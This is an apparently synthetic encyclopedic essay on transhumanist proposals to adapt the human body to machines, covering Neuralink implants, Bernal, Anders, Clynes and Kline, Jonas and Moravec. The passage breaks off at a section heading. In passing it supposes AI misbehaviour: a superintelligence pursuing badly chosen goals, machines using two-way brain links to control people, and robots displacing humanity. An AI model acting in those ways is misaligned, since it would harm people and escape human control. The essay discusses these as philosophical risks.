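# Adapting the Human Body to Machines: Transhumanist Proposals, Objections from Human Nature, Autonomy and Identity, and Existential Risk

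## What is proposed, and the terms of the dispute

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. In one strand of it, writers since 1929 have proposed fitting the human body with implants or artificial parts so that people can live with, or keep up with, the machines they build. Since the 1990s, some have proposed this as protection against artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human ability. Critics answer that such changes adapt people to their devices. They doubt that someone altered in this way would still be human, in control of themselves, or even the same person.

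A recent case shows how far apart the modest and ambitious versions are. In October 2025 surgeons in London placed an implant in the brain of Paul, a man with motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. The next day, according to UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*, he moved a computer cursor by thought and went home, where he now practises with the device. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes the implant. The British study will take up to seven people who cannot walk and have little or no ability to use a computer or phone by hand.

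Others present the same implant as the start of something much larger. In *The Merge*, a story for *LIFE* magazine, the journalist Ashlee Vance calls its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, "the start of a new era for humanity", and says "the Merge" is Silicon Valley's name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Musk gives a defensive reason in a remark quoted by Fortune (2022), arguing that humans "will be left behind" even if AI turns out to be benign, but that with an implant "we can actually go along for the ride".

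In this dispute, merging means joining a person and an AI system so closely that they think or act as one system. Nobody has done that. So far there is only an experimental medical device with a few dozen users. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had permitted a "pivotal" trial in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease. A pivotal trial can support a later application to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) gives the company's count as more than thirty participants to that date. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that permission to run a trial falls well short of approval of the implant.

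### A scale of integration

The proposals differ in how much of the person a machine takes over and how hard that would be to reverse. A user can put down a handheld tool, such as a hammer or a phone, and can take off a worn device, such as a hearing aid or a headset, in seconds. An implant sits inside the body and usually takes a surgeon to remove. A replacement goes further, with an artificial part doing the work of a missing organ or piece of the brain. The most extreme proposal is to run a whole mind on a computer, with no living body.

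The dispute is about implants, though not all of them, and hardly anyone objects to hammers or hearing aids on the same grounds. Doctors fit a million heart pacemakers a year, according to Synchron, a company that makes a rival brain device, and these cause no philosophical controversy. Yet a pacemaker patient is a cyborg in the original 1960 sense, an organism with built-in artificial parts that help it regulate itself. Paul fits that definition less well, since his implant regulates nothing in his body. The objections therefore seem to concern an implant's location and purpose, since the mere presence of a machine under the skin cannot explain them. The brain is the organ with which a person deliberates and remembers, and an implant for a healthy person needs a different justification from one for a paralysed person.

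Replacing brain tissue with an artificial part raises a further difficulty, because the lost tissue may have carried some of what made the person who they were. An artificial hip doesn't pose this problem, nor does an implant that only records brain activity and leaves the tissue in place. Some writers imagine surgeons exchanging the parts of a brain for artificial ones, a few at a time, while it keeps working. If completed, the procedure would leave a functioning brain with none of the original in it.

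Running a mind on a computer depends on the philosophical claim that the mind reduces to information, so that a machine could in principle have one. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, identifies this claim as the core of transhumanist thinking. He traces its application to survival back to Robert Ettinger, the American physics teacher who began the movement for freezing the dead. In a 1965 book, Ettinger suggested that a person's identity might continue after biological death on a non-biological platform. A reader who rejects the claim about information has a reason to reject running a mind on a computer, the last step, but may still accept all the steps before it.

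According to Farman, transhumanists describe the scale of the change in two ways. They argue that humans have always used tools and evolved along with them, so cyborgs only continue this history in a more complex form. They also forecast a radical break, after which superior machine intelligence leaves the human condition behind. Both can be true, since the changes might begin with something familiar and end with something very strange. But then the familiarity of the early changes is weak evidence about the later ones, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Critics who object to the most radical changes because they join flesh to machinery must in turn explain why the objection doesn't also apply to pacemakers.

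Merging with AI has no fixed place on this scale. One person could delegate most of their thinking to an AI system through a phone, while another could have an implant that only moves a cursor. How closely the person and the AI work together, and which of them decides, matter at least as much as where the hardware is.

### How a brain-computer interface works

Current arguments about merging mostly concern the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records or stimulates brain activity and links it directly to a computer. An implant like Paul's moves a cursor in five steps.

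1. Electrodes, or some other sensor, pick up the activity of the brain. Neuralink uses 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 threads, so fine that a robot has to insert them. Synchron delivers its electronics by catheter, roughly as a cardiologist places a stent, in order to avoid open brain surgery.

2. The device records. Neurons produce small electrical changes when they fire, and chips in the implant process these signals and send them wirelessly to an application outside the body.

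3. A trained model decodes the recording. It learns from examples in which the patient tries to make a known movement, and it then estimates the intended movement from new activity. The fit is imperfect and needs regular calibration, which is part of what Paul practises. In October 2026 Neuralink described training its models on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings, so that the software no longer starts each task from scratch. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* relays one striking result: engineers moved a model from one participant to another, kept 99% of its internal settings fixed, and still beat the second person's existing decoder. That is a company's account of a single experiment on two people, so it is thin support for any general claim that brains are interchangeable to a decoder.

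4. The software issues a command to a machine. The machine may be a cursor, a robotic arm or a voice synthesiser. It may also be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) describes a trial at the home of a man with ALS, who silently pronounces "Hey, Neuralink" and formulates a task, whereupon the agent Grok takes over the operating system and does the work.

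5. The user perceives the result and adjusts. Participants start by trying to move a hand and after some minutes no longer think of the hand at all, according to the company's description in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The person is learning the device while the model learns the person.

The link to Grok looks like the nearest thing to merging so far, but the man still gives an order and a program carries it out, just as when someone speaks to a phone, except that the order travels by a different route. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink has tested the prototype with one participant and has published no detailed figures on its speed, accuracy or reliability.

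In the fifth step, the information returns to the user through the eyes and ears. The implant itself only reads brain activity. Other devices stimulate neurons by passing current into nervous tissue, which changes what the neurons do. Deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease have done this for decades. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would also have to stimulate the brain, since it bypasses the eyes. The risks of reading and stimulating are very different. A device that reads can decode the user's brain signals incorrectly or pass private information to someone else, while one that stimulates can alter what the user perceives or feels, and perhaps what the user wants.

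### Therapy and enhancement

Therapy restores a capacity to the normal range, and enhancement raises it above that range. This distinction doesn't depend on whether a device reads or stimulates. Paul's implant, which reads, is therapy, and so would be Blindsight, which would stimulate, as long as it gave a blind person no more than ordinary sight. A healthy programmer who wanted Paul's implant to direct AI agents faster would be seeking enhancement, even though the device only reads.

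Neuralink states both aims in one sentence, proposing to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs today and unlock human potential tomorrow". Musk is blunter about the second aim. In remarks in IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026), he expects implants at some point to go beyond repair and augment intelligence, the senses and "bandwidth", the rate at which a person can exchange information with a machine.

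Therapy and enhancement are not always easy to separate in practice. Tesla Mag repeats a company claim that one paralysed participant, in his first week, controlled a cursor better than the average able-bodied person does with a mouse. If the claim is right, a treatment for paralysis took him past the normal range on one narrow task, and few would want to withhold it for that reason. The distinction still matters to the argument about AI, because therapy brings people up to ordinary human ability, which Musk expects AI to surpass. His argument for merging therefore requires healthy people to accept implants, and good results in medical trials do not show that they should, or that the benefits would extend to them.

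### What counts as an existential risk

The phrase "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he restated the idea in terms of premature extinction and the destruction of the potential for "desirable future development". His examples include a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem it has been given.

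Both versions concern the survival and prospects of intelligent life that began on Earth, and neither mentions *Homo sapiens*. A posthuman (a being descended from or made out of humans whose capacities far exceed those of any present human) would therefore qualify. Bostrom goes further by listing, besides sudden extinction, "crunches", in which human life goes on but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. By that standard, it would be an existential catastrophe if people remained as they are forever because they could no longer become anything else.

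Bostrom's list of existential risks also includes transformations that go wrong. These include "shrieks", where some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a very small part of what was possible and desirable, and "whimpers", where a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything that people now value. Under his definition, a merger with machines could therefore be either an escape from existential catastrophe or an instance of one.

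*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in a book critical of existential risk studies, *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar for existential risk needlessly high. His definition excludes disasters that bring mass suffering across the planet if humanity could recover from them. The objection has some force for proposals to alter the body, because a programme of implants might lower existential risk in Bostrom's sense and still do a great deal of harm that his definition leaves out.

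### Human nature, autonomy, identity

Critics of merging often run together three objections that need separate answers.

The objection from human nature concerns the kind of being that adapting the body to machines would produce. Suppose every child received an implant that abolished grief. The children might grow up free and remain themselves, but a critic could still hold that they had lost something that belongs to a human life.

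The objection from autonomy concerns who governs a being's actions. Autonomy here means acting on reasons and values that one can examine and endorse. If an implant let an AI system adjust a man's desires overnight, he would still be human and still be the same man, but he would no longer govern his own actions.

The question of identity is whether the person who undergoes the change survives it. If a woman's body died while a computer ran a perfect copy of her mind, she might be dead even if the copy were humane and entirely free.

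An answer to one of these objections may not answer the others. Transhumanists commonly deny that anything in human nature is fixed or sacred, and Farman observes a strong trend in anthropology toward the same view. This is a serious reply in the case of the children without grief, but it doesn't address the cases of the man with the adjustable desires or the woman on the table.

Both sides of the dispute appeal to "autonomy" but mean different things by it. When Neuralink promises to restore autonomy, it means practical independence, such as a paralysed person being able to write a message without waiting for a helper. The objection concerns self-government, which a device can put at risk even while it makes someone more independent. The speech implant involves both senses. Users formerly pressed a physical button to start and stop the decoding, but CHIP reports that the software now infers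 from brain activity when they intend to speak. This gives someone losing the use of their muscles more independence, but it also leaves a judgement about the user's intention to a machine. Fortune raises a more extreme version of the worry in reply to Musk, arguing that if the link runs both ways, superintelligent machines could use it to control the people who had hoped to keep up with them. This argument applies mainly to implants that stimulate the brain, so an implant that only reads brain activity gives little evidence about it.

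The three objections also differ in whether they describe an existential catastrophe as Bostrom defines it. A change in human nature is one only if something of value is lost with it. A loss of self-government could be one if it were universal and permanent. If every living person were copied, a critic who raises the identity objection would say that everybody had died in the process. But if the copies went on to flourish, this would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because Earth-originating intelligent life would have kept its potential.

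## 1929 to 1979: redesigning the body for space and machines, and the first objections

J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist, wrote one of the earliest detailed plans for a mechanical human body. McCray (2015) writes in *Worldly Devils* that Bernal believed rational thought and radical new technology could help society confront "three enemies of the rational soul". The World was the planet, with its limited resources and unpredictable environment, which people could overcome by leaving. The Flesh was the body. The Devil was each person's desires and confusions, about which psychologists could so far say very little.

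In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal argued that people had altered their surroundings for thousands of years, while their bodies had changed only through evolution, which was too slow to matter. Altering heredity, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane favoured, would also take a long time and could never overcome the limits of flesh and blood. Bernal preferred surgery, and he saw some precedent for it. The ape-ancestor who first picked up a stone had already added something foreign to his body, and clothes and spectacles were more lasting additions. For Bernal, the decisive step would be to put the foreign object inside living tissue.

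He makes two complaints about the body. The first is that it wastes energy. In a civilised worker, he says, the limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in the food and then need exercise to prevent disease. The second is that people will soon have to control machinery for which two hands and two feet are far too few. This second complaint judges the body by the equipment it has to operate, a practice that nobody objected to at length until twenty-seven years later.

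### A brain in a cylinder

Bernal tells a fable in which an eminent physiologist breaks his neck, or wears out his body beyond repair, and must give up either his body or his life. Since "it is brain that counts", he keeps his brain alive with a supply of fresh blood. Bernal thought this feasible because experimenters had already done it with a dog. A brain with no contact with the world would be as good as dead, so surgeons connect its nerves to apparatus that carries messages in and out. If the result proved tolerable, the operation might become the normal culmination of a life.

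A person would then live for 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. An unpleasant period of surgery would follow, which Bernal compares to an insect's chrysalis stage, and the person would then learn to use the new organs. The finished person is a short, rigid cylinder. The brain floats inside in a liquid like the fluid that normally surrounds it, and an artificial heart, lung and digestive system keeps it supplied. The eyes look into an optical box that can switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. The limbs are on the outside, arranged like a crustacean's. They range from fine manipulators to heavy levers, and some repair the others.

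Bernal considers the alternative of leaving the body alone and building more responsive controls outside it. He concedes that a surgically altered man might at first perform worse than a healthy one, though he would still be better off than a dead one. But he argues that human physiology must sooner or later become the limit on further development, and that the mechanised man has the advantage from then on. This argument gives a healthy person no reason to have the operation until external controls have stopped improving.

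Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could join a nerve to an electrical device, they could also join it, by wire or radio, to a brain cell in another person. He expected such links to become permanent, until several minds worked as one organism. Each would keep some individuality, because the connections within a brain would be denser than those between brains. As older members died, newer ones would replace them and the memories of the dead would pass into a common stock, so the whole would never die, barring accidents. He also foresaw a hierarchy in which some minds would keep others in working order. He does not say whether the minds given this job could refuse it or leave.

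Synthetic apparatus would eventually replace the brain cells themselves, and Bernal asserts without argument that this "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". The compound mind raises a similar difficulty, because Bernal writes as if the survival of a man's memories in a common stock guaranteed the survival of the man, though the two are different.

### Altered and unaltered humanity

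Bernal gave the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring". He was less sure whether everybody would take part. He noted that evolution seldom transforms a whole population, and that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He imagined that scientists, technicians and like-minded people, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would alter themselves and leave the rest as they were, which would avoid a struggle to change everyone. The majority, well fed and at peace, might ignore them as a few fanatics until it was too late to stop them.

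In 1929 Bernal also saw reasons to doubt that humanity would split. Science needed a growing number of routine workers and had to recruit talent from the whole population. Scientists were like other people in everything but their work, and the idea of founding a new species would have shocked them. Bernal judged that the balance was still against a split, but he expected it to shift as scientific institutions acquired large funds of their own and, in some future Soviet state, gradually became the government.

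He also describes what might happen to unaltered humans. While both groups still shared the earth, psychological and physiological discoveries could allow the rulers to maintain "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". If there was no room for both, the altered would reduce the number of unaltered humans. More conveniently, the altered could move into space and leave the earth to the old humanity as a human zoo, whose inhabitants would not know they were there for observation.

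In Bernal's forecast, people without implants lose control of their lives to the altered minority, whereas the objection from autonomy usually concerns the person who has the implant. Under Bostrom's definition, keeping unaltered people in a zoo or culling them would not count as an existential catastrophe if the altered branch flourished, so the definition covers very little of what most people would want protected.

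Bernal also saw dangers for the people who were altered. The mind developed together with the body, he writes, so surgery on one will change the other in ways nobody can predict at the time. He expected people to operate anyway, though the psychological effects might "wreck the whole organism". *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper notice from the time held by Papers Past, describes the essay as "briskly dogmatic", but Bernal admitted his ignorance on this point. He thought the risk worth taking because he saw such experiment as the essential quality of life.

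### Günther Anders and Promethean shame

The German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders gave a much darker account of the wish to rebuild the body. He had studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, fled Germany in 1933, and spent fourteen years in exile in the United States. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, Anders (1956) examined how modern products affected the people who lived among them. The first complete English translation, Christopher John Müller's *The Obsolescence of the Human*, appeared in 2025.

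Anders begins his argument with a visit to an exhibition of new technology in California in March 1942. He went with an acquaintance he calls T., and soon he was watching T. rather than the exhibits. Whenever one of the more complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also hid his hands behind his back, as though he were ashamed of how clumsy they were beside the machines.

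Anders thinks nobody can dispute that machines surpass people in strength, speed and precision, and that computing machines also make human thinking look poor. People could accept this calmly, as they accept that a crane can lift more than they can. In his account, however, they adopt the machines' excellence as the standard by which they judge themselves. By that standard T. has a defect he can never repair, because he came into the world by the old, haphazard process of birth, whereas engineers calculated every part of the machines in advance. Anders uses the term "Promethean shame" for the shame people feel at being inferior to the products they have made. The name is ironic, since Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for humanity, traditionally stands for pride in human powers.

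One objection to Anders is that people should be proud of machines because people made them. He replies that hardly anyone did. Ninety-nine people in a hundred encounter a computing machine as something strange, and factory workers contribute such small fragments that they can't recognise themselves in the result. Another objection is that the shame is just the familiar complaint that modern life turns people into things. Anders thinks T.'s condition is worse, because T. is embarrassed that he is not yet a thing.

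Anders is less convincing on the remaining objection, that nobody has observed this shame. He replies that ashamed people hide, and when they can't, they act as if nothing were the matter. That may be true of shame, but it makes his claim almost impossible to refute, since T.'s lowered eyes and another visitor's cheerful indifference would both confirm it. His supporting cases are also weak. One is the fashion for polished fingernails, which he interprets as an attempt to make the hand look like a manufactured object. He admits that he exaggerates, but defends exaggeration as a method that, like a microscope, reveals phenomena that would otherwise be invisible.

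The later steps of Anders's argument do not depend on the shame. People who take the machine as their standard may rebuild the body out of ambition or professional duty, or under orders. In Anders's best example, an American air force instructor told his cadets that the human being, as nature had produced him, was a "faulty construction" for the tasks at hand. Anders replies that a human being is not a construction at all, and can seem a bad one only to somebody who has already decided to regard everything as equipment.

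Anders thinks the instructor would call machines adaptable and human beings rigid, reversing the natural defence of human beings as living and adaptable. Engineers redesign their products every day, but the man who builds rockets has practically the same body as a cave dweller. So when an aircraft could in principle fly higher but the pilot could not stand it, the pilot appears to be the inflexible part. Anders says that Icarus himself now fails, rather than the wax on his wings as in the ancient story.

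### The four gaps

Anders calls the growing distance between people and what they produce the Promethean gap. He regards the Marxist idea that culture and thought lag behind economic change as one instance of it, and names four others. In each, one human capacity outpaces another.

Günther Anders argues that people can make things whose effects they cannot imagine, and his standard example of this gap between making and imagining is the hydrogen bomb. The gap between doing and feeling is as great. "We can bomb hundreds of thousands into the ground but cannot sufficiently mourn them", he writes in a passage of the new translation quoted by Dawsey (2026) in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*. A third gap separates knowledge from conscience. The fourth, which Anders introduces with the words "finally and above all", lies between the manufactured device and the human body, because nobody designed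 the one to fit the other. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* counts six gaps in the same book, adding the Marxist one and another between production and needs.

He illustrates the gap in feeling with an American bomber pilot. After the war the pilot tried to grasp what he had done to the cities below him, failed, and withdrew to a monastery. A year later newspapers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it." Surgery could not have helped him understand, and neither could making him faster or tougher. This matters for later proposals to merge with machines, because a device that closes the gap between body and machine may leave the other three as wide as before. It could even widen them by letting its user do more without helping him imagine or regret more.

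The gap between people and their products could be closed by changing either one, and Anders doubts that people are the right one to change. He writes that products may be changing too fast and may require something impossible of people, whose capacity to adapt has limits. He wants philosophers to trace those limits for imagination, feeling and responsibility as carefully as Immanuel Kant traced the limits of reason.

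Reading this as a defence of a fixed human nature is hard to square with Anders's earlier work. According to Political Theology's *Promethean Speculations*, the young Anders described the human being as an unfinished creature with no set purpose, added to a world that was already complete. The two positions are compatible, though only just, because a creature with no set purpose can still have a body that breaks under a certain pressure. But by holding both, Anders gives up the easy argument that altering people is wrong because it departs from what they are for.

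### Human engineering in practice

Anders says that people in T.'s position would most like to become machine parts themselves. Because they cannot, they reform the body as far as it will go, which is what he means by human engineering. His examples are physical trials already under way in military aviation. If a machine will expose its operator to extreme cold, the experimenters build an icing chamber and train the body in it. They build a low-pressure chamber for high altitudes and a centrifuge for violent acceleration.

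Experimenters find the point at which the conditions are only just bearable, train the subject there until it becomes more or less tolerable, then move the limit a little further out and begin again. A doctor might run a similar test to learn how a healthy body works, but the human engineer, as Anders describes him, is looking for places where the body's limits are still vague enough to shift.

Nobody in this procedure asks what would be good for the person in the chamber. Advertisers had long manufactured people's desire for goods, but Anders describes a market in which the device is the customer and people compete to supply it with a suitable body. People come to treat the next technical step as something they ought to take. Educators once held that a child's talents deserved every chance to develop, and he says people now feel the same obligation towards equipment, even the hydrogen bomb.

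Anders imagines a specialist who, when asked what will become of the human being who undergoes all this, points vaguely over his shoulder and says the question belongs to another department. He doesn't know which department, or whether it exists, and he would think it unprofessional to find out.

Here Anders overstates his case. American engineers of the period commonly used "human engineering" for the opposite practice of arranging dials, seats and controls to suit their users. They were asking whether the person or the machine should adapt, and often decided that the machine should. Anders's examples still hold, since no arrangement of dials will help a pilot who faints in a tight turn, but they concern the limits of human tolerance and are weaker evidence about ordinary equipment. Later readers have stretched the term further. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* describes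 social media as now carrying out human engineering wholesale. This broader use omits the feature that made the 1956 cases so clear, which is that an experimenter deliberately changed a body to meet a specification.

### Cyborgs and Space

Four years later, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline of Rockland State Hospital in New York proposed going much further than the centrifuge, and they presented it as a liberation. Clynes designed physiological instruments, and Kline, a psychiatrist, directed the hospital's research. They first gave their paper in May 1960 at a symposium sponsored by the Air Force School of Aviation Medicine, which belonged to the same circles as Anders's instructor.

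Clynes and Kline (1960) open *Cyborgs and Space* with a fish that wants to live on land. It could carry water with it, but that would be precarious. If it were clever and had a good laboratory, it might instead build a device that let it breathe air. They compare astronauts in a sealed cabin to the fish carrying water, and warn that "the bubble all too easily bursts". They therefore propose changing the astronaut with drugs and devices, without altering heredity.

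The body keeps its temperature, blood pressure and chemistry within narrow limits, mostly without conscious effort. This is called homeostasis, and Clynes and Kline wanted to extend it with artificial parts. They defined a cyborg as an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". The word "unconsciously" is essential, because a device that needed its wearer's attention would not work the way the body's own regulation does.

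They included a photograph of a 220-gram rat with a small pump under its skin. The pump, which S. Rose had invented, used osmotic pressure to release a drug slowly and continuously. Some versions could deliver a hundredth of a millilitre a day for 200 days. The caption calls the rat "one of the first Cyborgs", which stretches their own definition, because a pump that releases a drug at a preset rate doesn't respond to anything in the body and so doesn't regulate it.

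They proposed adding a sensor and a controller to turn the pump into a regulator, and used blood pressure as an example. Let *p* be the pressure that the sensor measures and *r* a reference value suited to conditions in space. The controller calculates *r* − *p*. If the difference is positive, the pressure is too low and the pump releases a drug that raises it. If it is negative, the pump releases a drug that lowers the pressure by widening the blood vessels. The sensor then measures again, and the loop continues without the astronaut's attention. They note that this assumes someone knows the best blood pressure for space. Someone must also choose *r*, which is of little interest for blood pressure but would be of considerable interest if the same technique were applied to mood.

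The purpose of automatic regulation, they write, is to leave the astronaut "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Without it, he must constantly check and adjust things merely to stay alive, and so "becomes a slave to the machine".

### Which description fits which alteration

Anders seems to contradict Clynes and Kline because he asks a different question about the same activity. They ask whether a device reduces the astronaut's work, while he asks whose requirements determined the change in the body. The proposals in *Cyborgs and Space* differ considerably on both questions.

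Protection against radiation fits the paper's description best. A sensor would detect the radiation and a pump would inject the right dose of a protective drug. Nobody would choose to spend a voyage watching a radiation meter, and the astronaut wants the protection that the device is meant to provide.

The artificial lung is more drastic. An "inverse fuel cell", powered by the sun or a nuclear source, would split carbon dioxide, remove the carbon and return the oxygen to the body, making breathing unnecessary. The astronaut could still switch the cell off and breathe normally wherever there was air, and could also function in places without it, so it is hard to call this a surrender to the machine. If Anders's complaint is that people reduce themselves to a single function for the sake of a device, it doesn't apply to the lung.

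Anders has a much better case against the drugs for wakefulness. On flights of up to a few months, Clynes and Kline wanted to use them to limit astronauts to a few hours' sleep a day at most, and they claimed that efficiency tended to rise under such a regime. The drugs make the same person available for a longer shift, without any sensor or automatic regulation and without relieving the astronaut of a task. This also fits the cycle Anders describes, in which someone finds the body's limit and moves it.

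For voyages of a year or more, the proposal is instead to cool the astronauts and let them sleep. An active person uses about ten pounds of oxygen, fluid and food a day, or 3,650 pounds a year, and a cold, sleeping one uses much less. The limit on the ship's supplies determines how the body is changed, as Anders would expect. The sleeper is also not free to explore, create, think or feel. Still, someone who badly wanted to reach a distant planet might choose the cold sleep to get there, as a patient accepts an anaesthetic to have an operation. Anders's description explains how the requirement arose, but it does not by itself show that the astronaut would be wrong to accept it.

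One of Clynes and Kline's proposals fits neither account. They thought it quite possible that someone on a long voyage would become psychotic, and they knew that people in that state often deny being ill and may refuse medication. They therefore suggested a pump loaded with antipsychotic drugs that a companion, or a controller on earth, could trigger remotely. Doctors sometimes treat hospital patients against their will, so the idea isn't monstrous. But the astronaut can't take off the pump and leave, and the people with the trigger would be inclined to treat denial as a symptom. A sane astronaut who quarrelled with mission control would struggle to prove they were sane. The same paper proposes that astronauts in extreme pain should be able to put themselves to sleep. The device for this could be almost identical to the pump, but the astronaut would decide when to use it.

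The phrase "slave to the machine" also blurs the difference between having to attend to a machine and depending on it. Automatic regulation removes the need for attention but not the dependence. An astronaut with a fuel cell for a lung would depend on it more intimately than on any cabin. Most people accept such dependence when the alternative is worse, as pacemaker patients do.

Clynes and Kline answer the question that Anders said nobody asked any more. Their closing sentence favours "adapting man to his environment, rather than vice versa", and their reason is that the bubble enclosing an astronaut can leak. But they compare only two options, changing the astronaut and enclosing him. Anders had already mentioned a third, sending an uncrewed probe, which needs neither an altered body nor a cabin. He wrote with some pity of engineers who sent recording instruments on flights they could not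 join.

NASA commissioned a study of the idea from United Aircraft, which delivered *Engineering Man for Space: The Cyborg Study* in 1963. It considered artificial organs, drugs and lowered body temperature as ways to reduce what a spacecraft must carry to keep its crew alive. The astronauts who went to the moon six years later relied on a cabin and pressure suits rather than changes to their bodies.

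### Machines or the people who own them

Anders writes throughout as though devices had wishes. But it is the air force that wants pilots who can stand low pressure, because it wants to fly at high altitude, and it employs the instructor, the experimenters and the cadets. Attributing the demand to the air force removes much of the mystery about the device's authority, and one can then ask whether the air force had good reasons.

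This is close to the criticism that Jason Dawsey, a scholar of Anders's work, makes from the political left. For Anders, Dawsey writes, "mechanization, not capitalism, is the source of this social pathology". In Dawsey's view, a theory built on a universal human failure to keep up overlooks the conflict between workers and owners and how the pursuit of profit shapes technology. Anders even claims that workers long to overcome their physical limits to meet the demands of production. Dawsey worries that someone who believes this cannot say who could resist or what they should try to change. *The Promethean Gap* makes a milder version of this criticism and proposes supplementing Anders with an account of how machinery comes to overwhelm living labour under capitalism.

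The criticism is right about Anders's wording. If a warehouse sets a pace that its workers' backs can't sustain, the firm is responsible for that pace, not the scanners the workers carry, and the firm could slow it down tomorrow. Blaming the injuries on the obsolescence of the human body would excuse the firm.

Ownership explains the cases from aviation and space less well, though, which weakens it as a complete replacement for Anders's account. Anders insisted that the problem was the same in Detroit and Peking, in Wuppertal and Stalingrad. Clynes and Kline unintentionally give him some support when they tell their American readers that Soviet researchers were already working in many of the same areas, including drugs and surgery to alter the sense of balance and lower temperatures to cope with low pressure. The Soviet Union had no private owners seeking a return on these experiments, but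 it was competing with the United States, and rivalry between states can push people to alter bodies as effectively as rivalry between firms. Recent arguments about brain implants also involve this kind of rivalry. Dawsey is right that social relations set the demands, but these relations include military ones that the abolition of capitalism did not remove.

### Hans Jonas's principle

Anders described a process but gave no rule for judging which changes to refuse. Hans Jonas, who had also studied with Heidegger, proposed one. Since the early 1970s he had been concerned with technologies that act on human beings themselves, unlike the steam engine, which stayed outside them. Public Discourse links this concern to Anders's gap, arguing that nobody can imagine what such power might do to our sense of what it means to be human. Jonas's rule, set out in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), translated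 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, is that people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

Jonas's principle imposes a duty to ensure that humanity survives ("permanence") and a duty about what kind of being survives ("genuine"), so a policy can fail even if it leaves plenty of descendants. For Bostrom, by contrast, flourishing posthumans would be enough. The inhabitants of Bernal's zoo, for example, survive comfortably and perhaps forever, but others manage their lives without their knowledge. This arrangement violates Jonas's principle, however well the altered branch does in space.

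How the principle applies then depends on what makes a human life genuine. If a genuine life requires the present body, it is difficult to see why a mechanical heart should be acceptable. Jonas gave great weight to the capacity for responsibility, and a person can keep that with very little of the original body. A brain in one of Bernal's cylinders might keep its promises, look after others and regret its mistakes. On this reading, the principle is a stronger objection to the rulers who keep the masses docile than to the cylinder. Excluding the cylinder as well requires a further argument, of the kind later writers tried to base on human dignity.

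Jonas was much stricter than Bernal about risk. Bernal had admitted that altering the body might wreck the mind, but recommended going ahead because daring was the essence of life. Jonas allowed individuals to risk what was theirs, but held that nobody may risk the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Under that rule, the physiologist with the broken neck may try the cylinder, since he has little else to lose, but his success would not justify a government putting everyone in one.

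## 1988 to 2014: joining machine intelligence so as not to be displaced by it

Clynes and Kline wanted to alter astronauts because an unprotected body dies in space. From the late 1980s, several writers on artificial intelligence made a similar proposal because they expected machines to become more intelligent than people. They thought people might have to join with these machines or be displaced by them.

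If people alter themselves to keep up with machines, the alteration has no natural stopping point. Engineers who free an astronaut from the need for air have finished that job, because a vacuum doesn't change. But machines keep improving, so this year's implant may be inadequate in five years. Günther Anders had noticed the same mismatch between changing products and an unchanging body, but he took it as a reason to ask whether people should be the ones to adapt.

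### Hans Moravec and the superior competitor

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described robots as humanity's intellectual offspring and expected them to succeed humans. People who wanted to join them could move their minds into machines. In his best-known scene, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of the brain, and writes a program that does what the layer does. The patient presses a button to compare the two. If the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on a computer.

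Writers now usually call this uploading. Moravec doubted it would let people keep up for long. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy report that he expected uploading to arrive after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. The human mind evolved for a very different environment, so an uploaded person would be weaker than a mind native to computers unless that person became something radically non-human.

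Moravec expected a contest for economic reasons. In his later book *Robot*, which Bill Joy (2000) quotes at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, he compares people to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge rose between the two American continents, placental mammals with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems moved south and displaced almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argues that robot industries in a completely free market would likewise compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

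The robots in this account need not be hostile. Moravec also thought governments could tax the robot industries and use the money to support people in high style, perhaps for a long while. This remedy involves no surgery, but it lasts only while human governments can still collect the tax.

### Vinge's case for intelligence amplification

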